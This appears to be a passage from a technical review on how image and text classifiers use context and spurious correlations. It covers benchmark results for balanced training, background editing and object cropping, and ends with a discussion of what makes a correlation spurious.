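| Data set | Standard training | Cells balanced by dropping | Adapted frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| CelebA | 95.9 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| MultiNLI | 82.7 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 88.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |

Dropping scores low partly because its training sets are smaller, so its scores overstate how much ignoring context hurts performance. Adaptation helped most on Waterbirds, whose test images contain many more of the rare pairings than its training images do.

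The method needs context labels during training, although a preliminary experiment gave good worst-group results with up to 90% of those labels missing. Sun and colleagues also note that some uses forbid relying on features such as a patient's sex, even when doing so would improve accuracy.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes another way to adapt to a new site without labels from it, which is to predict approximate labels from the object's own features. Suppose a shape classifier is right 80% of the time and labels 77% of the animals on sand "camel". The true share of camels, after correcting for the classifier's errors, is (0.77 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 95%. The paper proves that a classifier barely better than chance is sufficient, given enough unlabelled pictures, if object and context features are independent within each class at that site.

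If this condition fails, the answer can reverse. If dunes hide the animals' legs and the shape classifier is right only 60% of the time on sand, it will label 59% of the animals there "camel". A developer who still assumes 80% accuracy will estimate the share of camels at 65%, just below the two-thirds threshold, so the model will call the blurred animal a cow.

### New backgrounds and blurred objects

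In most tests of balanced training, a model does better by ignoring the context. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, added a test in which using the context helps. They pasted ten kinds of everyday object onto ten plain colours or ten kinds of scene, and in training each kind of object usually appeared on its own matching background. One test paired clear objects with random backgrounds. The added test kept the matching backgrounds but damaged the objects with blur, noise, fog and similar effects.

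Among the 170 networks trained on each data set, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. The correlation between the two scores was −0.94 in the colour data and −0.88 in the scene data. Five methods designed to make networks rely on the object, including group DRO, lowered accuracy on damaged objects in the colour data, and four of them also did so in the scene data.

Part of this conflict comes from the tests. In the test with damaged objects, the background always matches the object, so a network that looked only at the background could score 100%. On random backgrounds, the same network would do no better than guessing. Real contexts predict the object less reliably than the matching backgrounds but better than the random ones.

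Ying and colleagues also changed how much trained networks relied on each kind of feature. Weakening the background features in the scene data raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 0.35 points but lowered it on damaged objects by 0.92 points. Across the networks trained on colours, average accuracy on the two tests was highest when reliance on the object was intermediate. This fits the desert example, where the ground should determine the answer only when the shape is unclear.

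Their own training method supplements ordinary images with two kinds of edited image. Some show an object on a random background, as in background swapping. Others show a background with the object blacked out, and the network is trained to label the background. This keeps the background features available without training the network to label empty sand as a camel. Lynch and colleagues use that error as their criterion for harmful reliance on context.

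| Data and training method | Random backgrounds | Damaged objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, standard | 29.1% | 95.2% | 62.2% |
| Colours, best earlier method | 41.1% | 92.7% | 66.9% |
| Colours, edited images | 43.0% | 92.0% | 67.5% |
| Scenes, standard | 35.4% | 71.9% | 53.7% |
| Scenes, best earlier method | 36.9% | 71.3% | 54.1% |
| Scenes, edited images | 36.8% | 73.9% | 55.3% |

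Training on the edited images improved both scores over standard training on scenes, so the two scores do not always conflict. On colours, it improved one but lowered the other.

### Looking at the object and the scene separately

Another option is to make one prediction from the object and one from the whole picture, then choose between them. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, do this in three steps:

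1. A detector draws boxes around likely objects without naming them, and scores how much each box looks like a complete object.
2. A classifier makes a prediction for each box and for the whole picture.
3. The program multiplies each prediction's confidence by a box score, using the highest box score for the whole picture, and keeps the prediction with the largest product.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two models: ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP 2, which was trained on images paired with text. In Hard ImageNet, objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions.

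| Test pictures | ConvNeXt, whole picture | Object only | Combined | SigLIP 2, whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

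Cutting away the background usually helped ConvNeXt when the background was misleading, and hurt both models when it was informative. The combined prediction avoided most of the losses but reduced ConvNeXt's gain on ImageNet-A.

These differences reflect more than the value of context. On Hard ImageNet, the detector often chose the wrong region, and when the researchers told it which object to find, accuracy was higher than with the whole picture. On ObjectNet, trimming the edges of every picture raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 37.5%, so much of the gain there may come from enlarging the object.

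The background of a mushroom photo may carry biological information, because many species grow in particular habitats. BioCLIP, a model for identifying species, fell from 18.6% to 13.6% accuracy when given only the mushroom, though Janouskova and colleagues note that the mushrooms were also hard to locate. On the dog pictures in Spawrious, whose test backgrounds are deliberately misleading, a network trained on cropped dogs reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the combined prediction and 80.9% for the whole picture.

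### Clear objects among unusual neighbours

*Stranger Things* shows how much context affects current models when they should not need it. Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 scenes in which the objects are meant to be fully visible. Each scene has a target object and up to five neighbours, which are either all usual or all unusual for that target. The table gives scores for a fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier and for Co-DINO, an object detector. Their scores use different measures, so they can be compared within each model but not between the two.

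| Model and surroundings | No neighbours | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, usual | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| DINOv3, unusual | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| Co-DINO, usual | 90.8 | 85.5 |
| Co-DINO, unusual | 87.9 | 77.3 |

Usual neighbours did not raise the scores, and unusual ones lowered them much further. With four neighbours, DINOv3 scored 40.6 points lower in unusual surroundings than in usual ones, and Co-DINO scored 8.2 points lower. A model that gave context the right weight would barely be affected by it in such clear scenes. The benchmark does not test damaged objects, so it measures only how much context can hurt performance, not how much it can help.

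To reduce the harm, the researchers paste extra objects into training photographs and favour those that seldom appear with the main object. With their settings, an object that never accompanies the main one is about 33 times as likely to be chosen as one that always does. This goes beyond balancing, although the original objects stay in the photographs and preserve many of the usual pairings. The DINOv3 scores were:

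| Training | All photographs | Usual neighbours | Unusual neighbours | Generated scenes, objects never seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| Objects pasted at random | 82.1 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 95.0 |
| Unusual objects favoured | 82.5 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 96.1 |

Random pasting produced most of the improvement. The last method also trained on some scenes from the program that made the benchmark, so the real photographs are the fairer test. On those photographs, accuracy rose whether an object's neighbours were usual or unusual. Breaking up familiar combinations therefore need not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, at least when the original combinations remain in training.

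### Common sense and world knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that fully balancing a text data set would leave too little to learn from word combinations and would also remove knowledge that a reader needs. They cite an estimate that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit, so readers have to fill in the rest with whatever is most likely.

Their main example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?". When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer was Joe Biden, but it was Donald Trump in a conversation about 2019, and the fictional Josiah Bartlet in one about the first season of the television series *The West Wing*. A system needs a default answer for when nobody mentions the year or the series. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift. If half of the gifts in a training set pleased their recipients and half disappointed them, a model could not learn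 from it what to expect when a story mentions only the gift. The blurred animal is an example of the same problem, with an unclear picture instead of an incomplete description.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that defaults can mislead, as when many people think that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because capitals are often a country's largest city. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between occupations and gender, where they want to discourage a default. A sentiment model classified a review as positive with 99.99% confidence from a sentence about a film that had turned out differently than expected, "to my great surprise", although the sentence doesn't show whether the surprise was pleasant. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that models abstain or ask for more information in such cases.

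One reply is that a model can get this knowledge elsewhere. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves suggest that large language models may learn enough from general text to need few labelled examples, or none. A model could then learn the task from a small balanced set and get its knowledge about gifts and presidents from the general text.

The reply is plausible, but it assumes that the model keeps its defaults during fine-tuning. If gifts please and disappoint equally often in the fine-tuning data, a model that confidently expects pleasure has a higher loss than one that gives each outcome a probability of 50%, so training pushes it towards 50%. In the SpuriVerse experiments, fine-tuning only on misleading images lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, although that set was far from balanced. A developer can restore the lost information about animals on sand with a few frequencies, but no comparable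 table of frequencies exists for everyday knowledge. The argument is therefore much stronger against balancing everything than against balancing one factor that the developer has chosen and recorded.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Choosing that factor requires deciding which correlations are spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition, the usual one in statistics. In 126 papers, researchers objected to correlations because they fail on new data, in 104 because they are irrelevant to the task, in 80 because they can cause harm, and in 53 because a person would not use them. Many papers gave more than one reason.

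On one account, a correlation is spurious if it changes between settings. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* formalizes this by defining a feature as stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every setting.

The animal's own shape is a hard case for this definition. If a shape reading is right 80% of the time and half of all animals are cows, an animal that looks like a cow has an 80% chance of being a cow. If only 10% of animals are cows, that chance falls to 31%. Shape is therefore unstable under this definition, although nobody would call its link with the species spurious. The definition would avoid this problem if it required cows to look the same in every setting, instead of requiring an animal that looks like a cow to have the same chance of being one. The developer would still have to say which settings count because, as Bell and Wang point out,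 no correlation holds in every conceivable setting.

Under the statistical definition, a correlation is instead spurious if changing one thing would not change the other. Bell and Wang test this definition on the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, and neither affects the other, so their correlation is spurious. Yet it is stable enough that a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. The model would fail under street lamps, but someone who used it only on a dark coast would have little reason to remove the correlation.

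A correlation can also pass the causal test even though developers want to remove it. Adding "not" to a sentence can make it contradict another, so the word affects the label in MultiNLI. But a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears is still using a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* describes such features as necessary for the label but not sufficient. The model should use the word together with the rest of the sentence, which a yes-or-no test of causation cannot specify.

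The same pixels can be relevant in one task and not in another, because relevance depends on the designer's purpose. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a tench, a kind of fish. The only correct label is "tench", so the person counts as background, but if the label were "angler", the person would be the object.

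In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from three hospitals. The network learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. Whether this was a fault depends on what the network is for. If the hospitals want to predict how many patients will need treatment, the local disease rate is useful, though recording it would be safer than inferring it from a token. If a doctor wants to know what the lungs show, the token is irrelevant and may do harm, because a doctor who already allows for the local disease rate would count it twice. A balanced training set suits the doctor better because it leaves the disease rate out of the network's answer.
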